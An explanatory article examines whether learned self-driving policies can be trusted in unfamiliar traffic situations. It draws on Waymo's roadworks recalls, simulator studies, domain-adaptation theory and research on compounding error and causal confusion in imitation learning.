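# Whether learned driving policies can be trusted in traffic situations they were not trained on

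## What is a learned driving policy, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

A driving policy is the function that turns what an automated vehicle senses into a planned path, or into steering and braking commands. For about two decades, engineers wrote most of this function by hand as rules. In the driverless taxis of 2026, neural networks compute most of it, and the policy is called learned because the networks get their behaviour from training. It is hard to predict from a network's internals what it will do in a situation that its training did not contain.

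In April and May 2026, thirteen driverless taxis run by Waymo drove into stretches of freeway that road crews had closed. Six of them, in Phoenix, went past ramp-closure signs, and the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The company recalled 3,871 vehicles for new software. A general shortage of roadworks in Waymo's data is unlikely to explain the failures, because *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research dataset that already contained construction zones and road closures.

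An incident on the road can have many possible causes, which a simulator can test separately. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested several policies at roadworks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, then repeated the tests at the same spot with parts of the scene removed. When the main warning sign was removed but the obstacle was still in plain view, the score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), fell from 33.15 to 0.00 out of 100. The score of SimLingo, which uses a single front camera, fell from 75.74 to 56.12. TransFuser++ was already poor at roadworks, and CARLA only roughly reproduces real streets, but a fall to zero suggests that the policy was changing lanes in response to the usual look of a construction site rather than the blocked lane.

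People disagree about how far safe driving in one set of situations justifies trusting a learned policy in another. Some argue that traffic situations are so varied and unpredictable that safe behaviour in one does not show that the policy will be safe in the next. Others argue that networks with more computing power can make more complex decisions and can therefore manage unfamiliar situations.

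### What goes in and what comes out

The policy that Baniodeh and colleagues studied receives a tidied description of the scene: the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users over the past five seconds, the road as a set of line segments, and the recent state of the traffic lights. It produces the next eleven seconds of motion for eight road users, who can include the automated vehicle itself. It builds that motion step by step from a fixed list of small displacements, much as a language model builds a sentence from a fixed list of word pieces. If S is the scene and A_t is the set of moves that the eight make at step t, the model computes

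$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(A_t \mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1}, S)$$

The probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the scene and everything that has happened so far. Within a step, the model treats the eight moves as independent, so one road user can react to another's move only in a later step. The formula has no term for safety. The model estimates how likely different motions are, and the training data determine those estimates.

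That policy depends on other software to find the cars and cones, but a policy can also start from raw images. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presented EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent motion, and outputs a sequence of future waypoints.

### Modular, end-to-end and hybrid designs

In a modular system, separate programs find objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and control the vehicle, and engineers specify what each program passes to the next. Engineers can test each stage alone, but the system may handle badly anything they did not think to specify. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said Tesla's old modular code was easier to debug but that human values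 proved very hard to write down. One of his examples, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

An end-to-end policy uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a driving plan, without separately built perception and planning stages. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems this way, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts the developer Waabi in the same group. Tesla's network takes in camera images, navigation maps and data on the vehicle's motion. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

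Waymo uses a hybrid system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their positions. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A third network combines their outputs and proposes a path, which a separate validation layer then checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes this layer as a backstop that enforces physical limits and traffic law. The chip maker Nvidia also sells a hybrid, which pairs a safety-certified perception and planning stack with an end-to-end one.

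Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial reason to think so, since a higher bar favours the company with the longest record. Waymo's hybrid design also did not keep thirteen cars out of closed freeway lanes, some months after the company had publicly described its validation layer. A check for collisions and violations of physical limits would allow a path through a construction zone if the car could follow it without hitting anything or exceeding those limits.

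Systems with different labels also have a good deal in common. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" properly refers to a way of training, in which the error at the output is used to adjust every part of the network back to the sensors. Waymo trains its three modules this way. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it and suspects that the real differences are smaller than either camp admits. A system's label is therefore little help in predicting how it will handle an unusual set of cones.

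### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. In the simplest form, called behaviour cloning, developers give the network the situation at one moment of a recording, compare its output with what the human driver did next, and adjust the network to make the driver's action more probable. They repeat this across the dataset. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of test vehicles, and divided it into 541 million training examples. Developers need recordings of good drivers for this method, but they don't have to define good driving. However, the network gets no direct training on situations those drivers never entered, and it can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the driver's action, even if the driver wasn't responding to that cue.

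Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy drives, almost always in simulation, its actions earn rewards and penalties under a scoring function, and training makes the better-scoring actions more probable. In simulation, a policy can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and it can learn manoeuvres that no human demonstrated. What it learns still depends on which situations the simulator generates and how the driving is scored. Developers combine reinforcement learning with learning from human driving. Waymo long relied on manual driving data, and now also trains its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, using a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. When the Critic flags poor driving by a real vehicle, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on it.

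### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a distribution of possible situations. A new situation is in-distribution if it is of a kind found in the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. No moment in traffic repeats exactly, so any policy that works generalises in the weak sense of handling new examples of familiar kinds of situation. The dispute is about whether policies generalise in the strong sense of handling new kinds of situation.

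Developers do not always make clear which sense of "generalise" they mean. Wayve (2026) announced that its system had driven "zero-shot", meaning without prior training on the place, in more than 500 cities in a year. This is evidence that the system can transfer to new streets. But new cities still have ordinary junctions, queues and parked cars, so success there does not show how the system would handle a strange event, even in a city it was trained on.

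It helps to ask what exactly has changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues built pairs of routes in CARLA that hold the location and traffic constant and alter only one targeted thing. Examples from their benchmark illustrate four kinds of shift:

| What changes | In the training situations | In the test | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A pedestrian crosses the road | An animal crosses the road | Brake, as before |
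| Layout | A parked car juts into the lane, always in the same position | The same car stands at an odd angle | Steer around it on a slightly different path |
| Behaviour of other road users | An emergency vehicle takes priority at a junction | An ordinary car does the same | Give way, as before |
| The action required | Obstacles always leave room to pass | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait, which training never showed |

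The blocked road differs from the other cases in the table because it requires a response that no obstacle in training called for. A policy that classes a deer with pedestrians already has the right action available. Recognising a wall of trucks as an obstacle is not enough, because every obstacle in training called for driving around it. The categories can also overlap. Roadworks without their sign are a change of layout, but a policy that has relied on the sign will also classify the situation differently when it is missing.

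Whether a situation is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, not on how odd it looks to a person. The standard CARLA simulator has pedestrians but no animals, so a deer is new to a policy trained there, while a company that records driving on country roads may have thousands of deer in its training data. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial training set contains, so they often cannot tell whether a policy that succeeded on the road generalised in the strong sense or had trained on similar situations.

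### Tests, rare events and the limits of use

An open-loop test compares a policy's plan with recorded driving, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, on the road or in simulation, and its actions affect the situations it then faces. Waymo likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. If a policy drifts slightly towards a row of cones, an open-loop test records a small distance from the human's path and moves on to the next recorded frame, where the vehicle is back in its lane. In a closed-loop test the vehicle is still off course, and the policy has to make its next decision from a position that the human driver was never in.

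Neither kind of test can cover every situation, because driving has a long tail, a very large number of situation types that are each rare but together occur regularly. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so an event that occurs once in a million miles happens somewhere in the fleet every week. In discussing their own benchmark, Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that testing can by definition never fully resolve the long tail.

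Developers reduce the problem by limiting a vehicle to an operational design domain, the set of roads, areas, weather and speeds in which they intend it to operate. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and again after those in the Bay Area, then began to resume it with new software on 25 June 2026. It also tightened its weather limits after a separate defect involving flooded roads, according to NHTSA. Such limits work for conditions that someone can name in advance and check before a trip, such as heavy rain, but a vehicle can still meet roadworks with a missing sign on a permitted road on a dry day.

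### Average safety and safety in one situation

Waymo reported in December 2025 that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its vehicles had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. Even if Waymo's own figure is exactly right, it is compatible with the roadworks recall and with others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that in September 2025 a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then went on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. On faster roads, the vehicles might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

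A little arithmetic shows how both can hold. Divide all driving into types of situation. Let w_i be the share of miles that falls in type i, and r_i the crash rate per mile within that type. The overall rate is

$$R=\sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

As an invented example, if unsigned roadworks made up one mile in 100,000 and the policy crashed there a thousand times as often as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by only about one per cent. No one would notice that increase, but a passenger who entered those roadworks would still face a thousand times the usual risk.

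The formula also shows how an average can mislead about the future. The shares w_i reflect the roads where the company collected its record. When a service expands to freeways or to a snowier city, the shares change, and a type that hardly counted before may dominate R even though the policy has not changed. Mean time between failures has the same limitation. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving*, an older article from a company that sells rival technology, used that measure to argue that end-to-end systems might reach a few hours between failures, and that each further tenfold improvement would then be harder. Even a far longer mean time would show only how often failures happen, not where they cluster.

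Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides focus on different parts of this sum. Evidence that larger networks drive better is mostly evidence about R, or about prediction error averaged over a dataset. Doubts about unfamiliar situations concern individual values of r_i, including those for types nobody has listed yet. A low R limits how large r_i can be for common types, because they carry most of the weight, but it hardly limits r_i for a type with almost no weight.

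## Why might safe driving in one situation say little about the next?

A low average crash rate is evidence about a new situation only if that situation resembles the ones behind the average. Critics of learned driving doubt that it always does. In its boldest form, their case is the uniqueness argument:

1. Traffic is so varied and unpredictable that every situation is unique.
2. Safe behaviour in one situation is evidence about another only to the extent that the two are alike.
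3. Unique situations are not alike in the respects that matter for safety.
4. Therefore, a policy's safe behaviour in one situation is no evidence that it will be safe in the next.

The best-known critics hold something milder than this, and some of them have softened their views as driverless taxis have spread.

### Edge cases

The right response to a blocked lane can differ even when the street layout is nearly the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave examples from the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in his 2017 essay *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. A garbage truck blocking the lane will stop again every few yards, so a sensible driver takes the next side street. A delivery van is worth following once it moves. A gentle honk will usually get a texting driver to move, but it is rude if someone is helping a frail person out of the car. One morning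 Brooks found his only legal way out closed for construction and had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. He expected many more such situations in "thousands, perhaps millions, of unique neighborhoods".

A commenter named Brad objected that development teams already knew of any odd situation a person could think up in a few months, and were running a thousand variants of each in simulators. Brooks replied that he and Brad hardly disagreed. He was confident that the problems would be solved, but thought it might take thirty years in his neighbourhood.

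Brooks has since given Waymo some credit. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he wrote that the company "looks to have a shot at succeeding". By the summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he acknowledged that it "appears to have delivered" self-driving taxis, but pointed out that remote staff still give the cars commands. He does not expect driverless taxis on every street of his neighbourhood before 2035.

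A traffic situation can be new even when each part of it is familiar. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. By the company's account, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The cars could handle this kind of junction on its own, but meeting so many at once caused a problem that comparing one junction with another would not have revealed.

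In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (August 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted a 2016 interview in which he had said that the success of machine learning depends on how similar the test data are to the training data. A car that drove well in sunny Palo Alto might fail in snow, or among the more aggressive drivers of New York. A person with little experience of parades can still reason that there are a lot of people and that it would be best to wait. A car might fail to recognise the crowd because it does not fit what the car has learned about individual pedestrians.

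By 2023 Marcus accepted that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but he thought the rest still held, citing a driverless car that had just got stuck in concrete. In another essay, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he recalls that the neural networks in his early experiments generalised modestly but failed systematically "far from the training space". This allows for transfer between situations that are close together. His New York example looks weaker now that Wayve reports driving in hundreds of new cities. The parade is a harder case, because the car has to work out what is going on.

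### Does driving need general intelligence?

At the end of his 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that he suspected cars would have to be as intelligent as a human to handle all the edge cases. On LessWrong, a forum where AI is a common topic, people ask whether driving is "AGI-complete", meaning that it requires an artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In one post there, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, kraemahz (2022) argued that on unrestricted roads a car must predict people who may be trying to defeat it, for example by boxing it in, throwing paint at its sensors or posing as road workers to steal its cargo. The post also lists sinkholes and landslides.

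One reply was that people don't handle these situations especially well either. If someone stands in front of a car to delay it, a human driver has few good options. Another reply was that a car needs to make only the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, which is much less than general intelligence covers. Those decisions are quick, but they can draw on a great deal of knowledge. The same commenter passed on an example from Karachi, where drivers waiting at a red light on a quiet road will pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a mugger.

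Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a person at the wheel, and nobody claims that they have general intelligence. Driving in selected areas of some cities evidently does not require it. However, kraemahz had already made an exception for constrained urban areas, and whether driving anywhere without help requires general intelligence is still open. Waymo's record cannot settle that question, because when one of its cars gets stuck, a person can provide the judgement it lacks.

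### How rare must failures be?

Even if most of what a policy learns carries over to new situations, that may not be enough for safe driving. In the LessWrong post *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance argued that researchers judge AI models by their average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in ten billion decisions. Vance compared this with a text generator that its developers had made 99.997 per cent reliable, which is three failures in 100,000. A driver who made fatal errors at that rate would kill someone about every 330 miles.

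Commenters on the post objected that most driving decisions are not matters of life and death, because the next decision can correct them. But errors in an unfamiliar situation are unlikely to be independent. A policy that does not recognise a closed lane will probably not recognise it a tenth of a second later either. Suppose a driver gets one decision in 300 wrong, and someone dies only if four in a row are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of four in a row is (1/300)⁴, or about one in eight billion, which is close to Vance's figure for people. If they are not, it could be nearly as high as the chance of a single error.

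Vance wrote her post before Google's project, which became Waymo, had deployed at large scale, and that part of it is out of date. Her wider worry was about systems that are almost always safe but fail badly in conditions nobody anticipated. A short demonstration cannot rule this out. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, on a ride Waymo gave him around Palo Alto in about 2014. The ride was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close, but "it still took a long time". At 100 decisions per mile, a ten-mile ride contains a thousand decisions, far too few to tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in ten billion.

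### What survives of the uniqueness argument

The fact that every traffic situation is unique does not by itself make safe driving in one uninformative about the next, because unique situations can still be alike in the respects that matter. A mattress and a ladder are different objects, but slowing down is a good first response to finding either one in the lane. If unique situations had nothing relevant in common, nobody could learn from experience. No two moments of a person's driving are identical either, so thirty years without a crash would be no reason to accept a lift from someone, and driving tests would be pointless. Critics would also lose their own evidence, since an engineer could learn nothing from a failure at one set of roadworks about the next set.

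Whether safe behaviour carries over depends on which situations the policy treats as alike, and the policy may group them differently from how a person would. Most people would treat roadworks with and without a warning sign as the same problem if the obstacle is in plain view. But TransFuser++ failed completely in the CARLA simulator when the main sign was removed. It had apparently learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason that action is right, and this could not be seen from its score with the sign in place.

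Human drivers are much less exposed to the weaker version. Passengers and drivers have similar eyes and a similar understanding of the world, so a passenger can guess fairly well what a driver will find familiar. Roads also suit human perception. Some commenters on Vance's post attribute part of human reliability to a century of work by road and vehicle engineers, and to tasks that have evolved around the mistakes people make. Signs and lane markings make different places look alike to people, but a network may be responding to other features.

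The weaker version also supports only a weaker conclusion, that a person's sense that two situations are alike is not enough evidence that the policy will behave safely in both. It gives no reason to expect that a policy will fail in a given new situation, and the mismatch can even help, as with a policy that groups deer with pedestrians. Tests can provide better evidence, but only for situations that someone thinks to test. Waymo writes that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and recordings contain few of the dangerous ones because they are rare.

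### A mathematical version

The usual guarantees for learned classifiers assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. If they do, the error on a large enough sample will be close to the true error. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality behind this guarantee does not hold across two different settings.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a replacement for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lane ahead is closed. Let S be the old setting, T the new one, and h the rule that a network has learned. Then

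$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here ε_T(h) is the share of cases the rule gets wrong in the new setting, and ε_S(h) is the share it gets wrong in the old one. The middle term, ½d, measures how different the settings are. For each pair of rules the network could have learned, the share of cases on which the two disagree may change between settings, and ½d is the largest such change. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old setting plus new, that any single one of those rules achieves.

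If h\* is the best joint rule, then in the new setting h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the old setting by at most ½d. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose a network has learned to spot closed lanes on city streets, gets 1 per cent of city scenes wrong, and now moves to freeways. The largest change in disagreement between any pair of rules is from 2 per cent of city scenes to 6 per cent of freeway scenes, so ½d is 4 percentage points. The best joint rule is wrong on 0.4 per cent of city scenes and 0.6 per cent of freeway scenes, so λ is 1 point. The network's error on freeways is then at most 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 per cent.

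Now suppose that every closure in the city had both a warning sign and a row of cones across the lane. The network could have learned "closed if there is a sign" or "closed if there are cones", since both rules give the same answer on every city scene. If 30 per cent of freeway scenes are closures with cones but no sign, the rules give different answers on those scenes, so the middle term is at least 30 points and the bound rises to at least 32 per cent. If every scene in the new setting is a closure of this kind, the middle term reaches 100 points and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, which is uninformative because no error rate can be higher than 100 per cent.

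This is why the theorem guarantees little outside the training data. The cone rule would handle every unsigned closure correctly and the sign rule would miss them all, but the city data cannot show which rule the network learned, so the bound has to cover both. A more flexible network does not automatically improve the bound. If the network can learn a wider range of rules, λ can only fall or stay the same, but the middle term can only rise or stay the same, because more pairs of rules might disagree in the new setting.

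Developers can estimate the middle term without knowing the right answers in the new setting, but they need samples from it, and Ben-David and colleagues add a correction for sampling error:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here m is the number of samples from each setting, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, v, is the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million samples from each setting and a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, the correction alone is 68 percentage points. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, and there are no samples of an event that nobody has foreseen.

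The theory assumes that λ is small, which can be false. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, but generally not in New York City. If a policy's input shows the junction but not the city, any answer that is right in one place is wrong in the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats Ben-David's warning that when λ is large, no classifier does well in both settings, so training only on the old setting cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new one. Adding the car's location from a map to the policy's input would solve the right-turn problem.

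The theorem covers single yes-or-no answers, whereas each decision a vehicle makes changes what it faces next. It is also a worst-case result, and real networks often do much better than such bounds suggest. If the bound is useless, the theorem's assumptions alone do not let us infer good performance in the new setting from good performance in the old one, but this is not evidence that the policy will fail.

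### People learn to drive in under a hundred hours

Many people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of practice, then cope with plenty of situations their lessons never included. The Waymo research policy described earlier learned from more than four thousand times as much recorded driving. A driver can therefore generalise well from little driving, but networks seem to generalise much less well than people do.

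Learner drivers, however, bring years of other experience to their first lesson. A seventeen-year-old has spent more than 80,000 waking hours watching things move, guessing what other people will do and finding out what happens when objects collide. Lessons add the controls and the rules of the road. Marcus's driver knows to wait for the parade because of what they know about crowds, which they mostly learned outside a car. And although a hundred hours is enough for a licence, new drivers still crash more often than experienced ones.

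If general experience explains the difference, networks may be able to gain some of it too. Developers can start from a model pretrained on large amounts of text and images, as Waymo does with a vision-language model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. In 2017, Brooks was fairly sure that no deep learning network of the time could interpret a police officer directing several cars in turn. In August 2026, Waymo gave an officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of what its vision-language model is for, and said the model's hints help in situations "far outside its standard training data". Waymo gave no success rate, and said such models are too slow for real-time control and lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own.

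Pretraining could therefore bring a parade or a police gesture closer to what a network has already learned. It could also introduce errors. Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still "hallucinate", or produce confident falsehoods, and that a car on the road cannot hit refresh and try again. The problem of similarity also remains, because a model trained on descriptions of parades may still group situations differently from a person. Its developers would have to test whether what it has learned about crowds makes the car wait.

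## How does a trained policy go wrong when the situation changes?

A network can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still drive badly when the situation changes. Small mistakes can add up until the vehicle is in a position that does not appear in the training data (compounding error). The network may have learned to respond to an effect of good driving instead of its cause (causal confusion). Or several rules may fit the training data equally well, and training may have produced one that fails in other situations (underspecification).

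### Compounding error

Suppose a car driven by a cloned policy drifts slightly towards a row of cones. The drivers in the training data kept to the middle of such lanes, so the policy has learned from few images taken this close to the cones and few examples of steering back. Its next steering command is less reliable, and the car drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how fast the damage can grow. Let a policy π make T decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of decisions on which it differs from the expert, π\*, in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. If J is the total expected cost, then

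$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert would be, so its chance of making any mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be somewhere unfamiliar. In the worst case, every later decision is also wrong and adds the maximum loss of 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε.

If a policy has an error rate of 0.001, the chance that it makes a mistake in 100 decisions is at most 10 per cent. The penalty for a mistake is at most 100, so the extra penalty is at most 10 on average. At five decisions a second, 100 decisions take 20 seconds. For a 40-second drive the bound is 40, because doubling the number of decisions quadruples it.

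Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's driving. They then let the policy drive, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developers add these examples to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat. If a policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that its own driving produces, then

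$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If u is 1, the same numbers give an extra cost of at most 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for plain cloning.

That comparison favours DAgger, because the error rate refers to different situations in the two formulas, and 0.001 may be harder to achieve in the ones the learner gets itself into. The guarantee for DAgger itself also adds a constant, and it requires an expert who can label everything and a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. For driving, the size of u matters most. An expert can quickly correct a drift of half a metre, so u is small in that case. But if the wrong action puts the car in front of a truck, even an expert may be unable to undo it, so u can be as large as T and the bound goes back up to 10.

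In a racing game that Ross and colleagues used as a test, a simple controller learned to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Its falls per lap did not decrease as a human expert supplied more laps of good driving. The laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained to copy the expert often got stuck right up against one.

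Later proofs differ on how fast a cloned policy's shortfall against the expert must grow with the number of decisions, because they make different assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the growth need only be linear, even without an expert to label the learner's situations. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result requires that the same network makes every decision and that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the expert's action. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's relative shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

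Steering angles and braking forces are continuous, so a network will almost never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some continuous systems the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the system damps out disturbances by itself. Roughly, the recordings fit two possible vehicles that respond differently to the controls, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. In the paper's simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. These are worst cases, and the proof does not show that ordinary driving is one of them.

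Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem. Plain cloning works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, so extra data can help if it is more varied. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time also did better. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both ideas.

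Recent driving models are still trained on recordings with this gap. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) compared the training data of SimLingo, the single-camera model from the roadworks tests, with the situations it encountered when driving in CARLA. Near-collisions were far more common when SimLingo drove than in the recordings, and collisions accounted for about 80 per cent of its failed routes on a standard benchmark. The researchers think compounding errors are the likely cause, and they retrained the model with a new variant of DAgger. The collision count alone cannot confirm their explanation, because a policy can also hit something after a single bad decision.

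### Causal confusion

Compounding error starts with a mistake, and the policy may make that mistake because it learned the wrong reason for the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If a stop lasts three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the light is already on in 29 of the 30 braking frames. A network that learns "brake if the light is on" will therefore predict the driver's actions very well, but it will be wrong on the first frame, when the driver sees a pedestrian and starts to brake. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so the network never starts braking.

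The brake light is an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, and gave some imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. All the imitators predicted held-out examples of the expert's behaviour almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

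De Haan and colleagues also point to a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (an error of 0.834 against 0.989), so a developer who tested only on recordings would have chosen it. When the two policies drove, however, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the results varied widely.

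Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA, which they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a moment later, so zero speed strongly predicts not pressing the accelerator. Their policies learned this, and some stopped and did not set off again.

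"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" compares policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more training data, a larger share of runs failed because the car stayed still, and the policy trained on 10 hours did best in most of the tests. The extra hours came from the same small simulated town and mostly repeated common behaviour, which strengthened the policies' tendency to stay still once stopped. More varied recordings might have had a different effect.

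Hiding the car's speed from the network would remove this shortcut, but the network needs the speed to control the car. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visual cues such as the traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

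Other researchers have since tried to remove the misleading information more directly. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for policies that repeat the expert's previous action, and it works from recordings alone. ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving policy, used a simpler fix, which was to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples, according to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). Hiding inputs at random also helped in some of de Haan's tasks, but less than de Haan's own method did.

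A network that loses one cue can also find another that carries the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a policy for flying drones that copied its last velocity command. When the developers withheld that command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. A car has many such cues. For example, its speed can be read from the motion in the camera image as well as from the speedometer.

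*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tries to limit the problem by changing the network's design. One branch builds its picture of the scene without access to the car's own motion and plans from that picture. The network then combines this plan with one that does use the motion. The design relied less on the shortcut and did well on recorded driving. But Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, note that causally confused policies typically have low error on recordings and perform poorly when they control the car, so a good score on recordings is weak evidence that a remedy works.

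*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), published seven years after the first experiments, reports that shortcut learning is still an open challenge in end-to-end driving. It also reports that models can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and its route, without any view of the road.

Models that explain their decisions in words may have the same problem. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested how 13 models, ten of them built for driving, responded to hypothetical changes in real-world scenes. Most either overreacted or kept to their original planned path. Across the models, the quality of the stated reasoning had no statistical relationship with the quality of the driving. A correct explanation that the car should stop for a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the pedestrian caused the car to stop.

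Copying does not fully explain the harm that history can cause. *MOON* (2026) studied agents that navigate from written directions and found that their history of stored images made it harder to change course after a wrong turn. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced those images with copies of the current view or with noise. As a remedy, they clear the history when an alarm indicates the agent has gone off course. These agents were not driving cars, so the finding may not apply to traffic.

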